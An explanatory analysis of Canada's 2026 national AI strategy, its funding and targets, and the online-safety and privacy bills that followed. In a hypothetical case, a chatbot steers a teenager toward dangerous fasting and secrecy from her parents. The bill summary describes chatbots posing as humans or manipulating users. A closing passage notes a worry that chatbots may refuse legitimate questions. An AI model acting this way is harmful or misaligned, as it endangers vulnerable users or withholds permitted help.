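Pressure from Solomon's own party fits the timing better. At the Liberal convention in April, members passed resolutions to ban AI chatbots and social media for children under 16, and a senator reminded him of this a few days later. The Liberals also gained a majority in the House of Commons that month, through by-elections and MPs who switched parties. The government could then promise privacy and online safety laws with much more confidence that the House would pass them.

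### The United States and other partners

Relations with the United States explain Solomon's early reluctance to regulate better than they explain his later emphasis on safety. The Canadian Press traced a global turn away from AI regulation to February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance attacked such regulation at a summit in Paris. Carney replaced Trudeau a month later and took a new approach. In December, President Donald Trump signed an order to block US states from regulating AI. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, said this political climate made it harder to pass regulation in Canada. Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, said Canada was "a little bit shy" about taking a lead on international AI rules because of Trump and the large American technology companies.

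The same tensions strengthened the case for Canadian control. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel US companies to hand over data even if they store it in Canada. In an Ipsos poll of September 2025, 60 percent of Canadians said they could "never trust Americans the same way again", according to Policy Options. In the Senate, Solomon repeated Carney's line that Canada did not want to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the largest cloud computing companies. Canadian control was not a new aim, as it had been one of Solomon's four priorities since June 2025, but it now received more emphasis. It also carried a risk, because in 2026 the US Trade Representative listed Canada's sovereign cloud plan as a trade concern for the first time, as the University of Georgia's *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* (2026) noted.

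There is less evidence that ties with countries that favour regulation caused the shift. At the meeting where he announced the European agreements, Solomon said his position had not changed, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU wanted to cut red tape while keeping its AI Act. Canada also signed AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and the government promoted all of these deals as good for industry, innovation and jobs. Still, the European partnerships may have weakened Solomon's objection to regulating alone, because Canada was now working with governments that already had rules.

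### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including six children, and then herself. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had already banned her from the chatbot over worrying conversations but had not told the police. She got around the ban with a second account, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Solomon later said that OpenAI's software had flagged her case and that human reviewers had decided not to report it.

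Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa (Osman (2026), *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). After the meeting on 24 February, he said he was disappointed that OpenAI had presented "no substantial new safety measures" (Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026)). Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy replied to him in a letter (O'Leary (2026)). According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, OpenAI told the government it would now report conversations like the shooter's and promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

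On 4 March Solomon told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved an apology, according to The Canadian Press' *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology* (2026). He also asked OpenAI to review its past decisions on flagged users, to involve Canadian mental health and legal experts, and to open its safety procedures to the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that studies and tests AI risks.

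Several people connected the shooting with a change in policy. CIPPIC argued that it had taken a tragedy for officials to begin confronting the gap between what AI companies promise and what they do. Tworek told The Logic that a legal duty on platforms to act responsibly had become even more urgent, though she added that generative AI had already been worsening the problems of social media for months. Solomon made the clearest link in the Senate, where he rejected self-regulation in an answer about Tumbler Ridge and said that OpenAI's self-regulation had disappointed him. On 15 June, after the launch, an MP asked him what accountability measures were in place in light of the shooting. He pointed to new bills on online safety and privacy and to a larger budget for CAISI (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026)).

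However, the shooting cannot have caused the first delay, which Solomon announced two months before it happened. By then he was also planning the privacy bill and considering age limits for chatbots and a right to have deepfakes deleted. He did not rush to regulate after the shooting either. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said on 30 April, explaining that the government first had to see OpenAI's information. Earlier that month he had said CAISI had access to all the company's safety protocols, but he now said the two sides were still working out what access it would get. It was also unclear whether Marc Miller's online harms bill would cover chatbots. Global News reported on 29 April that Miller had promised it would, but Narcity reported a day later that the government had not decided.

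The shooting most likely made existing plans more urgent and made it harder for Solomon to defend voluntary promises by companies. It does not explain the new emphasis on jobs, and The Canadian Press did not mention the shooting when it described the wider shift on 27 May.

A second safety concern arose in April. The American company Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos, that could find weaknesses in computer systems, and had withheld it from the public while selected organizations used it to check their defences. The first question to Solomon in the Senate was about the model. He had met Anthropic's leaders that morning, and the Bank of Canada had already discussed the risks with major lenders. The concern gave the government another reason to stress safety, but it came too late to explain why Solomon had put "protect" first in his opening remarks that day.

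### What the wait cost

In April, Global News asked researchers and industry leaders whether the delay was affecting their work, and got mixed answers. The research institutes were still recruiting, and grants and investment were arriving faster than before. But to varying degrees, the same people said they found it hard to make long-term plans without knowing what the government wanted or where regulation was heading. They also said other countries were watching for Canada's next move.

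Julien Billot, who heads Scale AI, a federally funded network that promotes AI adoption by business, was among the more impatient. "We are still waiting for the signal," he said. Brian McQuinn, a researcher at the University of Regina, rejected the argument that laws cannot keep up with AI and asked, "how about we just start, at least?" None of the people quoted estimated the cost of the delay or named a project it had stopped.

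The government kept spending under existing programmes while the strategy was delayed. Solomon's office listed $417 million in investments from his first year, covering business adoption, research and quantum computing. The government had also begun to roll out its $300 million AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for processing power. Companies could apply to the fund without the strategy, but they did not know whether the fund would grow or what privacy rules they would face a year later.

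Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, defended taking more time, saying it was "more important to get it right than to get it fast". She also warned that the gap between AI and the country's ability to respond was growing every week. Josh Tabish of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, told BetaKit that it would be "easy to dunk on the government for taking this long", but that he was glad to see thoughtful policy taking shape.

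The best evidence that the delay improved the plan is the promise of a labour advisory group, which came after Solomon met union leaders in the spring. Critics had earlier complained that the Task Force leaned toward industry. It is harder to say how much of the final text dates from these months, because the government has not published the version that Solomon called "ready to go" in March.

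## The strategy's reasoning, targets and money

The government put protection first in AI for All, as Solomon had in the Senate in April. But it justified protection mainly as a way to get more people and businesses to use AI, which had been its aim all along.

### How the argument works

ISED starts from the claim that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and to use it they must learn how and trust it. This is why the government called trust the "north star" of the strategy and wrote that "trust makes adoption possible". But using AI does not guarantee that Canadians gain from it, since a company could adopt it to cut staff and pay a foreign supplier for it. The government therefore added that Canadians also need opportunities, such as good jobs and better public services, and enough control over the technology (which it calls sovereignty) to keep the benefits in the country.

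The government sorted the six pillars by these principles. Protection and alliances come under trust, skills and adoption under opportunity, and infrastructure and Canadian companies under sovereignty. In the official diagram, the word "adoption" connects all three. Some measures don't match their principle well. Many of those under alliances, for instance, concern foreign markets and reducing dependence on large technology companies, which have more to do with sovereignty than with trust.

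The strategy also has five priority sectors: health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. The government chose fields in which it thinks Canada can lead the world, and it will favour "dual-use" applications, which have civilian and military uses. Only health received its own money in June. Carney said the government would soon look at similar projects in energy, agriculture and transportation, but he did not mention manufacturing, according to the Prime Minister's Office transcript of his speech.

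The government has good evidence that trust is low. In a study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada ranked 42nd for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. Only 24 percent of Canadians said they had received any AI training. ISED concluded that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI.

Other figures in the strategy fit this conclusion less well. About 37 percent of Canadians use AI, which puts the country 15th in the world, so low trust has not stopped people from using it. Among businesses that do not use AI, 78 percent told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government calls this a "translation problem" and wants to offer practical applications for each sector. A company that sees no use for AI is unlikely to adopt it because of a new privacy law. Trust probably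 matters more to businesses that handle sensitive data, such as banks and clinics. For most others, advice, training and financing address the obstacle more directly.

### Whether protection displaced adoption

The government's aim of adoption stayed much the same, but it changed its mind about how to achieve it. It mostly treated the themes that Solomon had stressed in the spring as conditions for adoption. A year after Solomon's early warnings about over-regulation, the government wrote that trust is "not a brake on innovation" and that a country that protects its people can move faster.

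The government treated jobs in a similar way. It promised "pro-worker AI", its phrase for AI designed to assist workers rather than replace them. The government prefers this kind of adoption, but the strategy sets no limit on other kinds.

Some of the goals do not depend on businesses adopting AI. The government wants to protect children, elections and privacy for their own sake, and it regards reliance on foreign cloud services as a security risk. It also plans to act against "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal information to charge customers different prices. That would stop some profitable uses of AI. But the strategy has no general rule for conflicts between protection and adoption, so ministers and Parliament will have to settle them one at a time.

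### From 12 to 60 percent

The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034. Statistics Canada put the share at 12 percent for the year to mid-2025, so it has to grow fivefold in nine years, or by nearly 20 percent a year, compounded.

How hard the target is to reach depends on the path adoption takes. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again when only reluctant users remain. The table compares such a curve with two simpler paths to the same target.

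| Middle of the year | Steady growth of nearly 20 percent a year | S-shaped curve | Equal yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 2028 | 21% | 23% | 28% |
| 2030 | 29% | 34% | 39% |
| 2032 | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| 2034 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At a steady growth rate, yearly gains would start small but reach about 10 percentage points in the last year. On the S-shaped curve, the largest yearly gain would be about 7 points. According to ISED, 14.5 percent of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026. If they all did, Canada would be on the steady-growth path and slightly below the S-shaped curve, but some may not have followed through. Canada would also have to go well beyond today's leaders. The strategy gives adoption rates of 29 to 42 percent for small and medium-sized companies in the Nordic countries, although those rates will probably rise by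 2034.

Whether Canada meets the target will also depend on what the government counts. Its starting figure covers businesses that use AI to produce goods or services, while the target refers to businesses that "will have adopted AI tools", which could include a shop whose owner uses a chatbot to write emails. Canada is already much closer to the target by that looser standard. Nearly half of SME owners have tried generative AI, according to the strategy. *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) reports that the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federal lender to smaller companies, found that 30 percent of SMEs use generative AI. That share would only have to double to meet the target.

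The strategy already mixes measures of AI adoption. The government says that about 8 percent of SMEs have adopted AI and that SMEs make up 99 percent of businesses. Even if every large company used AI, the overall share would be only about 9 percent, not 12. The 8 and 12 percent figures must therefore come from different surveys or definitions. Unless the government sticks to one of them, it could appear to make rapid progress just by changing the measure.

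In his speech, Carney made the promised increase sound even larger by saying adoption would rise from "1 in 10" to "nearly two thirds", which understates the starting rate and overstates the target.

### Jobs and growth

The government worded its main job target in several ways. In the strategy's list of outcomes, it promised to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through AI adoption by 2031, but in the chapter on skills it projected "over 250,000". The launch release from the Prime Minister's Office gave a target of 250,000 new AI-related jobs over five years, while Carney said in his speech that economic growth "could lead to" that many. The wording matters for judging whether the government meets its target, because 10,000 jobs would satisfy "up to 250,000" but not "over 250,000".

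The government did not define an AI-related job either. ISED counts 150,000 jobs in Canada that are directly associated with AI. If the 250,000 new jobs are of the same kind, the total would have to reach 400,000 in five years, growing nearly 22 percent a year. If the government also counts any job a company adds after adopting AI, the target becomes much easier to reach but almost impossible to check. The strategy does not estimate how many jobs AI could eliminate, so even 250,000 new jobs would not show that employment had risen.

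A second target is up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031. Half would come from two existing programmes, one for student placements and one for summer jobs, so many would last only a few months. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026) treats the 90,000 as part of the 250,000. The government listed the two targets separately and did not explain whether they overlap.

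The government expects the strategy to help raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, by 3 percent, "representing nearly $200 billion". The $200 billion must be a total over several years, because Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year and 3 percent of that is roughly $95 billion. Hemmadi and Osman described it as almost $200 billion "cumulatively by 2031", though the strategy itself gives no date for this growth target.

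The numbers are at least compatible on this reading. If AI's boost to GDP grew in equal steps from 0.6 percent in the first year to 3 percent in the fifth, the extra output would add up to 9 percent of one year's GDP, or about $280 billion. A total of nearly $200 billion would therefore mean most of the gain came toward the end of the five years.

It is less clear how much of this growth the strategy would cause. The government cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years that compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent. The 3 percent target falls within this range, so Canada could reach it even if the strategy had no effect.

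Some of the economic figures in the official material are easy to confuse. The strategy cites estimates that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year to the economy by 2030. ISED writes that the whole digital sector contributes over $140 billion to GDP, whereas Carney said that AI had contributed $140 billion over the past decade.

The government cited no economic model for any of its main targets in either the strategy or the launch release, so readers cannot tell what it assumed about the speed of adoption, the gain per business or the jobs lost. The targets are therefore better understood as ambitions than as forecasts.

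### Where the money goes

The strategy's new and expanded funding consists of ten measures totalling $2.36 billion, close to the $2.3 billion a government spokesperson gave at the launch. Signal49 added up the items and reached about the same total.

| Pillar | Measure | $ million | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) | 50 | Expansion |
| Skills | CanCode, digital training for children and teachers | 30 | Renewal announced in April 2026 |
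| Skills | Creative Technology Program, for artists and other creators | 50 | New |
| Adoption | Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, for businesses | 500 | Addition to a $200 million programme |
| Adoption | First AI mission, on health | 200 | New |
| Infrastructure | Health Sector Data Space, to link health data for research | 100 | New |
| Infrastructure | VITAL, a platform for hospital data | 100 | Expansion |
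| Canadian companies | Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | New |
| Canadian companies | AI Compute Access Fund | 700 | Addition to a $300 million fund |
| Canadian companies | Commercialization at the national AI institutes | 130 | More money for existing institutes |
| **Total** | | **2,360** | |

Only four of the ten measures, worth $850 million, set up something new. The other $1.51 billion, or 64 percent, goes to existing programmes and organizations. Existing programmes can start spending sooner because they already have staff and rules, but relying on them makes the strategy less of a change than the launch suggested.

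Hemmadi and Osman noted that the government had already renewed CanCode in its spring economic update, with $30 million for two years, so this item was not new money in June. Without it, the total is $2.33 billion, slightly closer to the official figure.

The strategy lists its pillars in almost the reverse order of their funding. Measures for Canadian companies receive $1.33 billion, or 56 percent of the total, and adoption receives $700 million. Infrastructure receives $200 million, skills $80 million, and protection $50 million, or about 2 percent of the total. The alliances pillar has no sum of its own.

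This comparison is somewhat unfair to protection, because privacy and online safety laws cost the government little compared with what they may require of companies. A small budget therefore does not prove that the government cares little about safety. Spending on companies is also hard to separate from spending on infrastructure, because the Compute Access Fund supports both. Still, the government argues that Canada's main problem is that too few businesses use AI, yet it gives almost twice as much to pillar five, which mainly helps companies that build AI.

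The $2.36 billion also leaves out some expensive promises. The strategy gives no price for the public supercomputer, the national training initiative or the AI agents for every college and university student. Carney said in his speech that the government would provide nearly $350 million to expand the three AI institutes, increase research and recruit talent, but that sum does not appear in the strategy. It may include the $130 million for commercialization, though the government did not explain how the two amounts are related.

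Elsewhere in the document, the government refers to much larger sums that it had already announced.

| Earlier commitment | Sum | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian compute capacity | More than $2 billion | Existing investments |
| Venture capital, including for AI companies | $1.75 billion | Budget 2025 |
| Attracting skilled people from abroad | $1.7 billion | Budget 2025 |
| LIFT, BDC financing and advice for SMEs that adopt AI | $500 million | April 2026 |
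| Help with patents and other intellectual property | $159 million | Budget 2025 |
| AI matching of workers and vacancies on the federal Job Bank | $50 million | Budget 2025 |

These come to more than $6.1 billion, over two and a half times the June total. The venture capital and the talent programme also serve fields other than AI. The government did not present the money as new, and CFJC Today's total of $2.3 billion excluded it, but adding up every sum in the strategy would greatly overstate what Carney announced.

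The promised increase in output, nearly $200 billion, is about $85 for every dollar of the $2.36 billion in new money, or more than $20 if all the earlier commitments are included. Public spending on this scale could not produce that much growth by itself. The government must be relying on businesses to invest far more than it does, on the effect of its laws and purchases, and on growth that AI would have brought anyway.

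### The complaint about missing details

Some supporters of the strategy partly agreed with the Conservatives and independent experts who found it short on timelines and details. Arvind Gupta, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had sat on the Task Force, was generally encouraged but found some measures too vague to judge. "The words all sound really good to me," he told Hemmadi and Osman, "but I'd like to see the details." Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, welcomed the government's principles and ambition but said there was a long way to go between a new policy and its effects on the country.

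Investors responded more warmly to the strategy. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, quoted Ben Bergen, another Task Force member, who by then headed the Canadian Venture Capital & Private Equity Association. Bergen welcomed the strategy's ambition and said its measures could draw in private investment if "done right". Frosst and Bergen both had a stake in the plan because it favoured Canadian AI companies and their investors.

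Riehl found few details in the strategy on privacy protection or on how the government would regulate AI companies. Carney said that more information would follow within weeks, and a senior official promised details of the $500 million growth fund in the coming months. Hemmadi and Osman could not tell how the government would enforce some of the safety measures. They also noticed that the strategy omitted the Liberals' 2025 campaign promise of a 20 percent rebate on what smaller businesses spend on adopting AI.

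The government answered that the plan has to adapt. It wrote in the strategy that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate, promised to keep reviewing the document, and called "a commitment to dynamism" part of the plan. It also said it would refine the targets and order of later AI missions over time.

This is a fair reason not to fix every method in advance, since a government that had chosen specific AI products in 2022, before ChatGPT, would have had to start again within months. But it is a poor reason to leave out milestones, because a government can revise them and explain why. The main targets are set for 2031 and 2034, so voters will have no official measure of the government's progress before the next federal election, due by October 2029. The government did promise to track AI's effects on society, jobs and the economy through Statistics Canada, which would at least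 give voters data to judge that progress.

### Budget 2026

The next opportunity to fund the promises was the federal budget, which Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne presented on 5 November 2026. The government proposed $142.1 billion in new spending across all fields and projected a steady decline in the deficit, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026). The entire June package for AI equals less than 2 percent of that new spending.

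Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) is subtitled "Masters of our destiny", which recalls Carney's promise in June that Canadians would be "masters in our own house" in the virtual world too. The government still argued for both adopting AI and using it safely. The budget's economic overview has a passage on accelerating AI investment and adoption. Department of Finance Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), a chapter that also covers defence, lists the safe and responsible use of AI alongside online safety, privacy and the fight against fraud.

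Much of what the government offered on AI went beyond the June list. It proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada and money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026). Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the government also set aside $1 billion to bring AI into federal departments and services while cutting the public service by 10 percent by 2029. In *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026*, Kervin (2026) considered federal spending on information technology and changes to the research tax credit the main items for technology companies.

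The government had promised that by this budget it would explore ways to encourage reinvestment in new AI firms. It went further and announced the Canada Growth Incentive, a tax break created in response to entrepreneurs who wanted an answer to a similar American programme, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*.

The budget also changed some of the institutions on which the strategy depends. The government plans to merge BDC, which runs the $500 million LIFT programme, with Export Development Canada, the federal export lender. BDC employees at a technology conference gasped at the news, according to Soltys (2026), in *Budget 2026*. Jaxson Khan of the Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy told Soltys that the government had decided to "do all of the above" after going through the wish lists of businesses and entrepreneurs.

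It is not clear how much of the $2.36 billion promised in June the November budget funded. The best evidence of progress is on the largest item, $700 million for the Compute Access Fund, which makes up 30 percent of the total. On 26 November, three weeks after the budget, Solomon announced the next phase of the fund, which was by then worth $1 billion (Nichols, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). That equals the original $300 million plus the $700 million promised in June. The government has therefore gone ahead with this item, although the announcement does not show that the money came from the November budget.

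## Safety measures and the bills that followed

Within eleven days of launching AI for All, the government introduced Bill C-34, on online safety, and Bill C-36, on private-sector privacy. Both would impose new duties on companies. The rest of the strategy's protection pillar relies mostly on research, advice and voluntary cooperation from companies.

### Measures without legal force

The only new money in the pillar is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). The 2024 federal budget gave the institute the same amount over five years, but the government did not specify how long the new money must last. ISED lists three tasks for CAISI: tracking new risks, doing technical research and conducting "transparent evaluations of AI models".

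CAISI can test any model that the public can use. It needs a company's consent to examine a model before release or to review the company's internal safety procedures. The government did not promise to give it the power to demand access or to delay the release of a model that fails a test. Solomon faced this limit in April over access to OpenAI's safety protocols.

The government also promised to work with frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, and with other countries to protect critical systems from cyberattacks and threats to national security. The promise does not bind any of them. Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos from the public, and Canada had no AI law that would have required it to.

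A planned Canada Trusted AI Certification programme is meant to help people identify trustworthy products. The government did not explain who would award the certificates, what requirements products would have to meet or when the programme would start. As described, it would guide buyers but would not keep uncertified products off the market. Public agencies could increase its effect by requiring certification for the software they buy.

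Certifiers also need technical standards to test against. The Standards Council of Canada coordinates the writing of these standards, and the government promised to renew funding for the council's AI programme but gave no amount. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The government's only promise on labelling was to "work on" transparency, including watermarking, which means adding a software-detectable signal to AI-generated content. Bill C-34 would make part of this compulsory.

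### Chatbots under Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, Culture Minister Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, the main part of which is a new Digital Safety Act. The Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws respond to harm after it happens, while very little requires online services to prevent it. The bill covers AI chatbots as well as social media, settling a question the government had left open in April. It would be among the first Canadian statutes to impose direct safety duties on chatbot operators, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

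*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that the public can reach through a website or app, that converses in a human-like way, and that is "capable of being used" to simulate a lasting relationship such as friendship or therapy. A general assistant like ChatGPT could therefore qualify even if most people use it for office work. But the duties apply only to services with more users than a threshold the cabinet would set later, and to smaller services it designates as posing a significant risk. The cabinet could also exempt systems that serve a single purpose.

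| Sections | What a chatbot operator would have to do |
|---|---|
| 20–23 | Build in child-protection features set by regulation, and check ages if the service gives access to pornography |
| 49–50 | Reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content |
| 51–52 | Make the chatbot break off when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people |
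| 53–54 | Reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into an unhealthy attachment, or encourages self-harm, suicide or dangerous acts |
| 55–57 | Publish guidelines, let users flag problems and provide a contact person |
| 58 | Submit a digital safety plan to the regulator and publish most of it |

Harmful content has seven categories: intimate content shared without consent, sexual content involving children, content that induces a child to self-harm, bullying of a child, incitement to hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorist or violent extremist content.

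Most of these are duties to manage risk, so one bad answer would not put an operator in breach if its safeguards were adequate. For social media, the bill lists factors for judging adequacy, such as the size of the service, and specifies that operators need not unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot sections contain neither provision, so chatbot companies have less certainty than social media companies about how much they must do.

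The crisis duty is the most specific and probably the hardest to carry out. A chatbot would have to detect distress that people often express indirectly, and distinguish real intent from fiction about violence.

Even after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government did not require operators to report threats to the police, so a company in OpenAI's position could still decide not to. The new regulator would have to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. In their safety plans, operators would have to disclose their own criteria for contacting the police and how often they did so. A ministerial review, due to begin within three years, would recommend whether to make the guidelines mandatory.

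The bill also sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts on certain social media services. Liberal Party members had asked in April for the same limit on chatbots, but the government did not include one. Children could still use chatbots, with any parental controls and other design features the regulator required.

### Labels and deepfakes

Bill C-34 would require social media companies to label AI-generated content, although AI developers are better placed to mark it when their systems create it. The requirement would cover images, video and audio that people are likely to mistake for genuine recordings and that meet criteria the regulator would set later. Companies would have to label this content only as far as is reasonable. In judging their efforts, the regulator would consider whether detection is technically feasible and how often they label genuine recordings by mistake. The requirement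 would not cover text or private messages.

A separate section would require platforms to label harmful content that a bot had made more prominent by posting it repeatedly.

The labels help only a little to fulfil the strategy's promise to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation, because the seven categories of harmful content do not include political deception. A platform might have to label a fake video of a candidate, but it would not have to remove the video simply because it was false.

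The rules on sexual deepfakes are stricter. In December 2025, the government had introduced Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, to ban such deepfakes under criminal law. C-16 was still before Parliament when Miller presented Bill C-34, which includes a clause to update its wording if C-16 passes. C-16 would punish offenders, while C-34 would regulate the companies whose services they use. Once a social media company identified a suspected sexual deepfake, or a user flagged one, the company would normally have 24 hours to block access to it in Canada. If that failed, people could complain to the regulator, which could order the company to remove the image permanently. Chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk that their systems produce such images.

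C-34 covers an AI-made intimate image only if viewers are likely to take it for a real recording. An obviously artificial image would fall outside the definition, even if it humiliated the person it shows.

### The Digital Safety Commission

The regulator would be a new Digital Safety Commission with three to five full-time members appointed by the cabinet. It could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors and order companies to change their practices. It could also give accredited researchers access to some of the data behind the safety plans, though not to users' conversations with chatbots. Employees who reported problems at their company could ask the Commission to keep their names confidential.

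An operator that broke the act could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was higher, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. Disobeying an order from the Commission would be an offence, with a maximum fine of $20 million or 5 percent of global revenue. Companies could defend themselves by proving they had taken due care. The cabinet could make operators pay some or all of the Commission's costs. The November budget also proposed money for digital regulation and AI governance.

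### Bill C-36 on privacy

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June. It would replace Canada's 25-year-old privacy rules for business with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which recognizes privacy as a fundamental right. Companies would need valid consent before collecting personal information and would have to explain in plain language why they wanted it and what the consequences could be, according to JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026). For example, a company that wanted to train a model on its customers' messages would generally have to tell them. How much the Act protected people would depend on its exceptions, which the Canadian Civil Liberties Association considers too broad, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026).

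According to the law firm Torkin Manes, the bill treats children's information as sensitive by default, so companies would face stricter limits on collecting, using, keeping and sharing it. People of any age could ask a company to delete their information.

Companies would also have to be open about using automated systems for significant decisions about individuals, according to the Government of Canada (2026). Torkin Manes adds that they would have to give people a way to challenge those decisions. If a bank used software to reject a loan application, the applicant could find this out and contest the result. Bill C-27 had a similar disclosure rule, but C-36 changes the wording of the threshold at which it applies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

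The government presented the bill as a way to prevent surveillance pricing, but its text does not mention the practice, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*. Solomon wants to stop individualized prices when the harm outweighs the benefit, but allow loyalty programmes and discounts. He plans to ask the regulator for guidance, so companies do not yet know which individualized prices will be allowed.

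According to Gowling WLG, penalties would reach the greater of $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and the greater of $25 million or 5 percent for certain offences. The lower maximum matches the one in C-27.

The most disputed change is that Bill C-36 would give privacy oversight of businesses to the same regulator as C-34, renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The Privacy Commissioner would keep responsibility only for the government's own use of data. A critic quoted in BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"* pointed out that other countries tend to have an independent body devoted to data protection. Officials replied that people dealing with private companies would have a single regulator to turn to, according to FIPA's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*. That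 could help in cases involving children and chatbots, which often raise both safety and privacy questions. But the new commission would have to build from scratch the staff and experience that the Privacy Commissioner already has.

### How the bills would apply to one case

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a popular chatbot how to lose weight quickly. Over several weeks, the chatbot recommends longer and longer fasts and suggests ways to hide them from her parents.

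If the chatbot has enough users to fall under Bill C-34, section 49 applies, because it covers harmful content such as advice that could cause a child to develop an eating disorder. Section 53 would also apply if the chatbot had posed as a doctor. If the girl had written that she wanted to hurt herself, section 51 would have required the chatbot to stop and direct her to a crisis service.

Her parents could flag the conversation to the company and write to the Commission. The bill's formal complaint procedure covers only sexual content on social media, so the Commission would not have to rule on their case. But it could open an investigation based on their letter, ask whether the company's safeguards were adequate and order it to improve them. For a company with $20 billion in global revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million for a violation, and the maximum fine for defying an order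 would be $1 billion. The money would go to the federal treasury, so the parents would have to sue the company to seek compensation.

Bill C-36 would apply to what the company did with the girl's messages. If the company had used them to show her advertisements for diet products, the Commission could also investigate it for misusing a child's sensitive information.

Other dangerous advice is harder to classify. If the chatbot told her the wrong dose for a common painkiller, its answer would not clearly fit any of the seven categories of harmful content. Section 53 might still apply if the chatbot had encouraged her to take the dose or had claimed to be a pharmacist. If it had done neither, the mistake might break no specific rule unless the Commission added one by regulation.

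### Progress in Parliament

Bill C-34 is much further along in Parliament. The House debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December only one day of testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. He told the committee he was open to them.

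Bill C-36 started more slowly. In July, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) still listed the bill's introduction as the latest activity and showed no debate at second reading, when the House votes on a bill's general principle.

The bills would take time to come into force after passing. In June, officials expected the new regulator to take more than 18 months to become fully operational, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026), though the government could bring some provisions into force sooner. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reported that C-36 was not expected to take effect until about 2030.

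Regulating chatbots had support before the hearings on C-34 began. In June the heritage committee recommended a legal duty of care, an independent regulator and rules covering chatbots and deepfakes, according to Geist (2026) in *The Wrong Ban*. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records that Google and Meta said they were willing to engage with the government and that UNICEF Canada called the bill a "thoughtful first step". The Canadian Bar Association wanted amendments to protect children's distinct rights.

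The main dispute is over the minimum age for social media. Platforms could get an exemption by showing that they protect children adequately, but MediaPolicy.ca expects the ban to start before the Commission has approved any safety plans. Many adults could then have to prove their age, and a court might find that the ban violates freedom of expression. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can grant exemptions. The cabinet could delay it without an amendment, because the bill lets the cabinet choose when each section takes effect and which services the ban covers.

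Conservatives also consider the definition of hatred too broad. The bill does not order platforms to remove hateful posts, but the threat of large fines could lead companies to delete lawful speech or make chatbots refuse legitimate questions. Schuler reported in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked the committee to strengthen the Commission's independence and to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans.

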